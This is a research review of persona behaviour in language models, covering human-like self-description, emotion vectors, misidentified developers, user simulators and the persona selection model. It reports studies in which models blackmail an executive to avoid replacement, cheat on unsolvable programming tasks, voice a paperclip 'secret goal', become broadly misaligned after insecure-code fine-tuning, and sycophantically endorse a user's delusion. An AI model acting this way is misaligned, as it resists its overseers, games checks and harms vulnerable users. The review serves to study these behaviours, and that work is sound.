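A tuned assistant usually says it is an AI when asked, but at other times it may still write as though it had a body or a past. Marks and colleagues give several examples. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "our ancestors" needed quick energy and that "our bodies" still treat sugar as precious. Another Claude model, running a small vending-machine shop, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer and red tie. OpenAI's o3 claimed it had run code on its own MacBook Pro and miscopied a number that had wrapped onto another line of the screen.

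Marks and colleagues explain all three cases by saying that many of the personas a model learns in pretraining are human, so it sometimes writes the Assistant as a literal human. This explanation fits some of the cases better than others.

A model's use of "our ancestors" is the weakest evidence that human assumptions remain after assistant training. People write nearly everything about human evolution, so "our" is the normal word, and a model can use it without assuming anything about its own body. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) records a similar line, in which a system wrote that language use "is what makes us different than other animals".

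The navy blue blazer doesn't come from a stock phrase, and it's hard to see why a developer would reward a model for mentioning one. It could be an ordinary error, since models make things up on many subjects, but the model made up clothing that a human shopkeeper would have. The o3 case is more mixed. A model that can often run code may describe doing so when it can't because it is mistaken about its tools. That would explain the code, but not the laptop or the copying slip.

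### How often assistants write as people

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models, including four from September 2026, on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real chats with ChatGPT. A judge model checked the replies against rules for chatbots. One rule forbids words like "we" and "ours" when they imply the model is human, and another forbids inventing a home, hobbies or relationships.

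One of the two rules that models broke most often requires them to say they are AIs when a user seems to be treating them as a real person. They failed in 63 per cent of checks. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra, which broke the fewest rules overall, still broke this one 53.1 and 58.9 per cent of the time, respectively.

These figures are a poor guide to everyday use, because Huang and colleagues tested each rule only on messages where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 had already broken it in reply. Also, a model that doesn't mention being an AI has not thereby claimed to be human.

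Across all the rules, the violation rate for xAI's models fell from 67.3 per cent with Grok-3 to 13.8 per cent with Grok-4.7 in 19 months, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60 per cent. These companies presumably pretrain on much the same kinds of text, so most of the gap probably comes from post-training. If so, developers encourage many human-like manners, or at least leave them alone.

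Earlier models showed a similar mix of human manners and claims to a human past. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tested four models from 2024 in five-turn conversations with a simulated user. Of the 14 behaviours they counted, only validating the user's feelings and using first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Neither behaviour requires a human past, but when a user who got anxious at parties asked one model how it coped, it recommended arriving early and said it sometimes stepped outside for a few minutes.

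Most of the behaviours were more likely to first appear in a later turn than in the opening one, and after one human-like reply, another was more likely in the next turn. This would be expected if the model infers its role from the conversation, because each reply adds evidence about who is speaking. The same pattern could appear if users become more personal as the chat goes on.

An instruction can make a model stop acknowledging almost entirely that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open models four questions about their expertise, beginning with how they had acquired their knowledge. The system message assigned a profession, described an AI assistant or was empty. A judge model counted any acknowledgment of being an AI as disclosure, including a model's description of its training.

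| System message | Replies that disclose being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models described medical school and surgical residencies. The obvious rival explanation is obedience, since the message had told the model that it was a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. In a second experiment, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", and disclosure by the neurosurgeon rose from 22.7 to 66.6 per cent. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2 per cent. So the models could often disclose what they were and keep the role, but by default they treated the role as including a human life. (Some of the remaining silence may be literal-minded, because a question about where knowledge came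 from isn't plainly a question about anyone's true nature.)

### Conversations that move a model out of its role

*The Assistant Axis* studies persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like its default Assistant. No one assigned a profession in the conversations used to study this drift. The axis is the direction in a model's internal activity that separates the default Assistant from other characters. The paper examines it in tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

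In the first experiment, the models were steered away from the Assistant to see what would replace it. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. The replacement was not always human. Qwen was the most likely of the three models to invent a human life, while Gemma more often took on non-human characters and Llama's were about evenly split between human and non-human. Under strong steering, Gemma and Llama both tended to write mystical, poetic prose.

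To look for drift without steering, the researchers had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. They averaged the model's internal activity h over each reply and measured its projection ⟨h, v⟩ on the axis v, which is how far the activity lies in the Assistant's direction. The projection stayed in the Assistant's normal range during coding and writing but fell well below it in therapy-like talk and philosophy, for all three models tested and with all three simulated users.

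The latest user message mattered most to where the model's next reply fell on the axis, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slip with each turn. The message's content explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in that position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away. Part of this may reflect style, since comforting someone takes different language from fixing a bug, and a low projection doesn't prove that the model has taken on another identity.

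The researchers also tested whether low projections are correlated with harmful behaviour, by assigning a role in the first turn and asking a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The character also mattered, as demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about as far from the Assistant.

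That test used assigned roles, so the evidence about unprompted drift comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama answered approvingly when a distressed user hinted at suicide. A model might write such replies because it has inferred the role of close friend or fellow believer, or because post-training rewarded it for agreeing with people. The second explanation fits the researchers' description of Qwen's replies as sycophantic.

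### Keeping the Assistant in place

The proposed remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

τ is the minimum projection. If the projection is above τ, the last term is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5 when v has length 1. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical value and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

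The researchers tested the cap on prompts that ask the model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. Without the cap, these prompts worked between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the case studies with the cap, Qwen stopped endorsing the delusion and Llama identified the signs of distress.

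A reduction of 60 per cent would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of such prompts working. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same kinds of tests, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They had no frontier or reasoning models to test it on.

Longer sessions complicate the finding that coding keeps a model in role. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding sessions, where a model works through many steps on its own. Many drifted, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier conversation didn't reliably reset them, but a single reminder of the assistant role largely restored their usual manner. But on a separate test of keeping to a required format, the reminder worked no better than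 a similarly structured text that didn't mention a persona.

### Emotions taken from stories

Assistants also express feelings. Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and tended to reason worse when it did. Developers have little reason to reward panicked writing, though they do have a reason to reward enthusiasm about helping, because users like it.

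In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for what produces such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a direction called an emotion vector.

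The researchers then asked the Assistant to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting spreadsheets 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

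The vectors also affected the model's behaviour. In one version of the blackmail test, the AI can threaten the executive in charge of replacing it. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 did so 22 per cent of the time. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, while adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent of the time with it strongly added.

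Words associated with each emotion might explain some of this. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a partial replication with new stories, written under the same ban on naming the emotion. The researchers represented each story by averaging fixed vectors for its words, which don't depend on context. This method picked the right emotion from twelve options in 41 to 51 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent by chance. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activity therefore doesn't show that the model has a concept of it beyond the associated vocabulary.

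The steering results are harder to explain as a change in word choice alone. In one example, the model steered towards desperation cheated on a programming task while its written reasoning stayed composed. If the vector had only made desperate words more likely, they should have appeared in that reasoning.

A tuned model wrote the stories, so they don't by themselves show whether the emotions come from human text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors apply to users and fictional characters as well as to the Assistant. They also found that the tuned model and its base model had similar patterns of emotions just before the Assistant's reply, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. This suggests that the emotions come mainly from pretraining.

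Post-training strengthened gloomy and reflective emotions and weakened playful and enthusiastic ones. When the researchers asked about Anthropic possibly retiring the model, the base model, writing as the Assistant, denied having "a strong sense of self-preservation". The post-trained model wrote that there might be "something unsettling about obsolescence". On this prompt, the post-trained model gave the more human answer. The base model's denial resembles the stock sentences of earlier assistants, and the model may have learned it from them.

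Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and take no position on whether the model feels anything. Some of the situations that activate them have no human counterpart. In a long coding session, for instance, the "desperate" vector became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The model seems to have reacted to a token limit as a person would react to running out of time.

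### When nobody seems to be speaking

Without the chat format, a model might write like the people in its training data, but it can also produce a document with no speaker. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unformatted request for a poem about cats, it closed the quotation mark and brackets of a notebook file, then filled in the file's technical details, including the Python version, 3.12.7. The model apparently treated the bare sentence as more likely to be a line in a data file than a message to anyone.

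The same thing can happen inside a formatted chat. One message to Claude Opus 4.5 contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder. The model replied with the rest of a program for sending requests to Anthropic's models. Marks and colleagues point out that such programs put this placeholder between the human and assistant labels, so the real conversation looked just like code. Huang and colleagues found that models continued the user's text instead of answering it in 0.4 per cent of their checks.

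Unusual input causes these errors, and they don't mean that a tuned model reverts to a base model whenever the chat format is missing. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for producing anthrax, again without chat formatting. A model that only predicted documents would have written the next step, but Claude changed the subject every time.

### Answering to another company's name

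Some assistants correctly identify themselves as AIs but name the wrong developer. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own at least once. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. The paper used prompts designed to extract hidden instructions, so the rates for a plain question could be lower. In *STEMMA* (2026), which also used adversarial prompts, models that misstated their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

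This mistake has at least two possible sources. A model's web training data may include other assistants' chats, in which ChatGPT and Claude often identify themselves, or its developer may have deliberately trained it on another model's replies. *Just Ask* favours the second explanation and suggests that text from the prominent laboratories dominates fine-tuning data. Models from the Allen Institute for AI, which named both OpenAI and Anthropic, provide some support for this, since the institute took most of its example dialogues for Tülu 3 from models such as GPT-4o. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which some models direct users to another service's documentation, typically because general training data mentions popular services so often. That mistake fits the first explanation better.

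A list of wrong names can't separate the two, because the assistants that people discuss most online are also the ones developers are most likely to copy. The fine-tuning experiment with OLMo-3-32B comes closer. The model had read the same web text in every condition, but it called itself Claude far more often after training on Claude's replies than after training on human ones. At least for that model and that name, deliberate training had a far larger effect than anything it had read. (A developer can also build on another company's released model, in which case the wrong name is half right. And Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which may simply be an invention.)

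The wording of a question can also lead a model to misidentify itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked "Which version of Claude are you?", both answered that they were Claude 2.0. The question presupposed that they were Claude, and an agreeable assistant might go along with that regardless of what it had been trained on.

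Lehr and colleagues then assigned the models a name and asked them to match good and bad words with either that name or a rival's. Without a system message, GPT-4o showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini. It favoured GPT on 94.3 per cent of the words when told that it was ChatGPT, but on 0.2 per cent when told that it was Gemini. The effect also appeared with "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist. The assigned name influenced ratings of job candidates who had praised one model or the other, though mostly by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

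Even when given no name, both models still tended to match "me" and "myself" with good words and "them" with bad ones. People tend to think well of themselves, and the models could have learned the association from what people write. Post-training could also have taught it, by rewarding replies in which a helpful assistant says "I". A simpler possible explanation is that the models were only playing the part they had been given. Lehr and colleagues argue against this because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made little difference, but their test doesn't rule it out, since a model can be told to be neutral and still go on playing ChatGPT.

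## Can an assistant model still play the other speaker?

During pretraining, a model learns to predict both the person who asks for help and the one who gives it, so a base model should be able to write as either. Post-training mostly trains it to write as the helper. User simulation, in which a model writes the human's side of a chat with an assistant, lets researchers test how well it can still write as the person asking. Developers already use simulated users to test and train assistants without recruiting people, and they usually just tell an assistant model to act as a user.

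### A model trained on the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B to play the user. The model learned to predict the human's next message in 343,951 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. This reverses the usual loss mask, so the assistant's replies serve only as context. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details, and the model received this summary as its goal. The model also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply.

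The researchers compared this model, UserLM-8b, with assistants prompted to play users. They told the assistants to write short messages, spread a request over several turns and make occasional typos.

| Measure, per cent | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 81.3 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the goal summary | 24.0 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
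| Score for ending the chat when the real user did | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 0.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Keeps to the user's role | 63.3 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeps to its goal | 78.1 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

A low figure in the second row means the simulated user put the goal in its own words and revealed it gradually. The prompted assistants tended to copy the summary. They also hardly ever ended a conversation, despite instructions to do so once they had achieved the goal.

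Naous and colleagues tested whether a simulator kept to the user's role by having it ask an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it usually answered the question, as an assistant would. The smaller GPT-4o mini kept to the user's role 80.2 per cent of the time, so greater ability didn't help. The test is a little harsh, because a real user might also guess, and the researchers had no human score for comparison.

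The choice of simulator also changed how good an assistant appeared to be. GPT-4o solved 74.6 per cent of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did.

### Predicting what people say next

UserLM-8b had extra training on users' messages, so its success doesn't show what a base model can do without that training. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions. They treat a base model's prediction as an average over possible speakers, as in the role-inference formula. A short conversation leaves many speakers possible, so a base model's continuations should vary about as much as people's do. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training largely fixes the speaker's personality, whatever the conversation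 contains, because developers want an assistant with one consistent voice. Prompting the tuned model to act as a user then gives it an instruction to follow but doesn't restore the range of speakers.

The test used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table shows results for replies on Reddit.

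| Model | People's replies: base | People's replies: tuned | Own replies: base | Own replies: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 32.2 | 16.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 86.0 | 21.2 | 3.3 |

The tuned Qwen models assigned very high probability to their own replies when writing as a Reddit user, but people's actual replies were different. (Qwen3 14B also normally reasons before it answers, so it may assign low probability to any reply that doesn't follow reasoning.) On a measure of how closely a whole set of replies resembles people's, where 1 means indistinguishable, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the tuned models scored 0.41 to 0.90.

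In a travel-planning task, for example, the user has a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, the person and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the speaker. The tuned model said it was good, then added that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

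The base models weren't better at everything. Kang and colleagues also labelled each message in a set of booking conversations by what it did, such as giving information or saying thanks. On this measure, the tuned Qwen2.5 models were slightly closer to people than their base versions.

Naous and colleagues found the opposite for perplexity. On WildChat users' messages, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48.1 and the tuned version 21.4, when both had the goal summary. Differences between the two tests could explain this. Naous and colleagues included opening messages, which were especially hard for models without user training to predict. Kang and colleagues used only later messages from WildChat and gave the base models the conversation as plain text, a format that suits them. A base model's advantage therefore seems to depend on seeing enough of the conversation, in a familiar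 format, to infer what the speaker is like.

The difference between base and tuned models extends beyond conversation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, whose tasks included pressing one key for real words and another for invented ones. Base models predicted the participants' responses better than their tuned versions did in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

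Binz and colleagues found that tuned models' top predictions of people's choices were right less often than the base model's. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because a model that was only overconfident would give too little probability to people's less common choices, but its top prediction should still be right as often as the base model's.

### Matching the other speaker's style

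People tend to pick up the style of whoever they are talking to, which linguists call convergence. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models do this too. They used base and tuned versions of eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and dialogues from everyday life, film scripts and radio interviews. After five turns, the model took over one speaker's lines for the rest of the dialogue, and the researchers compared its lines with the originals. They measured similarity in length as

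similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of a reply and of the message before it. A 10-word reply to a 30-word message scores 0.5. They applied the same formula to the frequency of common words such as pronouns and articles, and also measured how many words and proper names a reply repeated.

Base models generally matched the other speaker more than tuned models did, and often more than the original human had. The tuned models were often closer to the human level, except that they repeated too many proper names. This need not contradict Kang and colleagues, because a model can adapt to its partner about as much as a person does and still not write like one. Some of the matching was accidental. The largest Llama base model used few quantifiers such as "some", so it matched every message that contained none. All the models also received an instruction to continue the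 conversation, which is an unnatural prompt for a base model.

Both kinds of model also distinguished between the two speakers, which is a more useful result for role inference. On most measures, a model's lines were more like the earlier lines of the person it replaced than like the other person's, and the same was true of the original human's lines. Tuned models can therefore follow a particular human's style from the text, at least for a line or two.

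Assistant models are less reliable at playing the other speaker over longer conversations. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of AI agents with assigned roles. Agents sometimes dropped their own role and mirrored their partner, much like the early chatbots that took on the identity of the character they were talking to. They did this in up to 70 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the task, and mostly after seven or more turns. Requiring the agents to reply in a structured format reduced the rate to 9 per cent.

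### Newer assistants as users

Assistants have improved greatly since GPT-4o, but much less at playing users. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, October 2026) tested several recent assistants in this role on 2,000 tasks taken from real chats. A conversation counted as natural if at least one of three detectors classified the user's messages as more likely real than simulated. A valid conversation also had to convey at least 80 per cent of the task's requirements, end properly and avoid faults such as repeating a message word for word.

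| Simulated user | Requirements conveyed | Natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.1% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

Assistants playing the user wrote too much and revealed their requirements too early. Real users stated 56 per cent of their requirements in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stated 70 to 77 per cent. Real users typically used 34 words per requirement, while GPT-5.6-Sol used 83.

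UserLM-8b had the opposite problem of leaving things out. In the earlier result, GPT-4o solved fewer tasks with UserLM-8b as the user, but some of those failures may have happened because GPT-4o never received all the instructions.

To make UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on users' messages, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = q × (c + n + t)

where q is 1 if the conversation has no basic faults and 0 otherwise, c is the share of requirements conveyed, n is 1 if a detector takes the messages for a real user's, and t is a small bonus or penalty for ending at the right or wrong time. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the model settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled it, and only 11.3 per cent of its conversations then passed as natural in the final test.

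The 71.8 per cent figure comes from a lenient test, because a conversation has to pass only one detector. A detector trained to spot UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of 9.4 per cent of being real, compared with 96.4 per cent for people's. The version trained with fine-tuning alone did better on this test, at 25.3 per cent, so reinforcement learning seems to have added recognisable patterns.

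Training an assistant with an unrealistic simulated user also works poorly. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulators. One simulator was Qwen2.5 14B Instruct prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on the user's side of WildChat. In a study where 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side, they preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the original assistant 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1 per cent of the time.

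Better prompts helped somewhat. On a test based on real chats, the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator beat the original in 55.4 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 59.9 per cent when each conversation started with a real user's message, and to 61.3 per cent when the simulator had personas such as an impatient user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 68.4 per cent. Larger role-playing models brought no clear gain, but the largest fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0 per cent. The advantage was greatest in creative writing and role play, and there was no clear difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

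### Lost knowledge or a strong default?

Assistant models might play users badly because post-training erased what they had learned about people who ask for help, or because it made them so likely to write as the assistant that they rarely write as the user. If the knowledge is still there, a small change should be enough to make them play users well again.

Fine-tuning can make an assistant model much better at playing the user. When Gul and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to play a user, 2.6 per cent of its conversations passed as natural, and fine-tuning raised this to 68.2 per cent. But the fine-tuning used well over 100,000 conversations, which might be enough to teach the model the role from scratch rather than restore an ability it already had.

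Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b from a base model, then trained a second version on the same data from the tuned Llama 3 8B. The second version kept to the user's role 95.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the first, but its messages were less convincing. The AI detector rated them 56.5 per cent likely to be human, compared with 80.2 per cent for the first version. Assistant training evidently hadn't made the role harder to learn, but it had left habits of style that a million training examples didn't remove. The lasting effect on style is still uncertain, because Gul and colleagues also started from a tuned model, and theirs passed as natural more often than UserLM-8b. Their newer data may account for that.

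Kang and colleagues' "tandem" method needs no retraining. A base model drafts several possible user messages, and a tuned model picks one without editing it. On Reddit, when Mistral's base model wrote the drafts and tuned Qwen3 14B chose among them, the selected messages scored 0.93 for similarity to people's messages. When tuned Qwen3 chose among its own drafts, the score was only 0.73. So the similarity comes from the base model's drafts, not from the tuned model's selection.

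In the booking conversations, the tuned model's choices brought the sequence of requests, answers and thanks closer to the human pattern than either model did alone. A tuned model can therefore pick out a suitable user message that it would be unlikely to write, just as the chatbots in LIGHT could often name the right speaker while writing as the wrong one. But selection didn't always help. On overall similarity in the same conversations, it raised the score of Mistral's drafts from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowered that of Qwen3's base drafts from 0.71 to 0.40.

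The chat template also affects how well a model plays a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* trained models to write in the user's turn, but an ordinary assistant may play a user better when it writes in the assistant's turn. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that models kept to the user's role better when the researchers swapped the labels, so that the simulated human's messages appeared in assistant turns. Post-training has taught models to follow instructions in assistant turns, including instructions to play somebody else.

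In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 models each answer a question, then opened a user turn and had the same model continue, without telling it to play anyone. A judge model checked whether the new message reacted to the answer. When the software always picked the most likely token, Qwen3.5 27B never wrote a message that reacted to the answer after school mathematics problems, and it often repeated the original question. When the software also sampled less likely tokens, 22 per cent of its messages reacted to the answer. The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it must already have been able to write such messages.

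This test may underestimate the models, because it counts a new, unrelated question as a failure. A person with a list of mathematics problems might well move on to the next one after a correct answer.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the user's role inside a tuned model, Qwen3.5 9B. They had it comment on 720 real chats, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and subtracted its average internal activity as the assistant from its average as the user. Then they asked the model to write a request for help with a given task and steered it in the direction of this difference. Its requests became shorter and more casual, and their average score for resembling a real user's rose from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. The steered requests also scored higher than those the model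 wrote when a prompt told it to write like a user.

Steering adds no new information about how users write, so the model must have kept some of that knowledge through post-training. But the steering direction captures something closer to a caricature than to a particular person. Strong steering raised the share of conversations that the simulated user would abandon early from 48 to 67 per cent, but did not improve predictions of when the real user had left.

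These experiments mostly suggest that models have a strong default towards the assistant's role, though some may have lost more of the ability to play the user than others. In the test by Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reacted to the answer in only 0.1 per cent of the user messages it wrote after mathematics problems, even with the less predictable sampling. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did so 47 per cent of the time after difficult science questions, so that model still had the ability in some subjects. Nobody has run the same test on the base versions of these models, which OpenAI hasn't released, so it is unclear whether post-training removed the ability in mathematics or pretraining never taught it.

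## Is the assistant a character learned from human text or something new?

Post-trained models write as the Assistant by default, though with some effort they can still write as other people. The Assistant may be a character like any of these, which post-training picked out and developed. If so, developers could predict a lot about it from the people and fictional characters in the training data. But post-training may instead have produced something that no text describes, and those people and characters would then be a poorer guide to it.

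### A character picked from many

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named their theory of the Assistant the persona selection model. According to the theory, pretraining teaches a language model to write as many kinds of speaker, and post-training selects and refines one of them. They acknowledge that the general idea is older, but they turn it into a rule for predicting what training will do. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that message.

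If the Assistant is a character learned from human text, other people's conversations should have a lasting influence on it. Post-training changes which traits the Assistant has, but it would mostly draw on traits the model had already learned by predicting other speakers. In situations that post-training doesn't cover, the Assistant should act like the people or fictional AIs it most resembles.

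Marks and colleagues started a reply from Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". It's hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. This suggests that the model filled in a missing detail about the character from what people had written about AI. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the opening forced the model to name one.

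### Training examples as evidence

In a stricter version of the theory, fine-tuning works roughly like Bayes' rule, with each training example as a clue about who the Assistant is:

p(r | x, y) ∝ p(r) × p(y | x, r)

Here r is a possible character for the Assistant, x is the user's message, and y is the reply in the training example. The sign ∝ means that the two sides are equal up to a final rescaling.

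Suppose the model gives a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being an honest programmer and 1 per cent to it being a malicious one. (The numbers here are invented.) A user asks for ordinary code, and the reply in the training data contains a security hole. An honest programmer would write such a reply one time in a hundred, and a malicious one half the time. This example raises the probability of malice to 34 per cent, and a second such example raises it to 96 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have been equally likely to provide it, so the example would not have changed the probabilities.

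Real models do something similar. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This behaviour, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a longer list of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course.

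In inoculation prompting, developers use the same principle on purpose. If the training replies contain something undesirable, developers add a request for it to the training prompts and leave the request out after training. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting and doesn't encourage bullying the way praise for real bullying would.

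The theory also covers cases where the new character isn't bad. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can make it answer that the United States has 38 states, presumably because someone who used those names would have lived in the 19th century.

### Looking for the character inside the model

Nadaf contrasts this explanation with a less psychological one, in which training on bad code happens to change parameters that also affect other behaviour. To see whether a suitable character already existed, Nadaf had an ordinary assistant, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, process the same replies twice, once with a system message describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a system message describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two runs was similar across four unrelated subjects.

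Removing this part of the model's activity during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects made the model more broadly misaligned. This fits the idea that the data is evidence about the character giving the answers, since someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be reckless in general.

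Other results fit the theory less well. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The theory predicts the opposite order. Removing the reckless activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the removal may simply have prevented it from learning from the training data. And because Qwen had already been through post-training, the experiment can't show that the reckless character came from pretraining.

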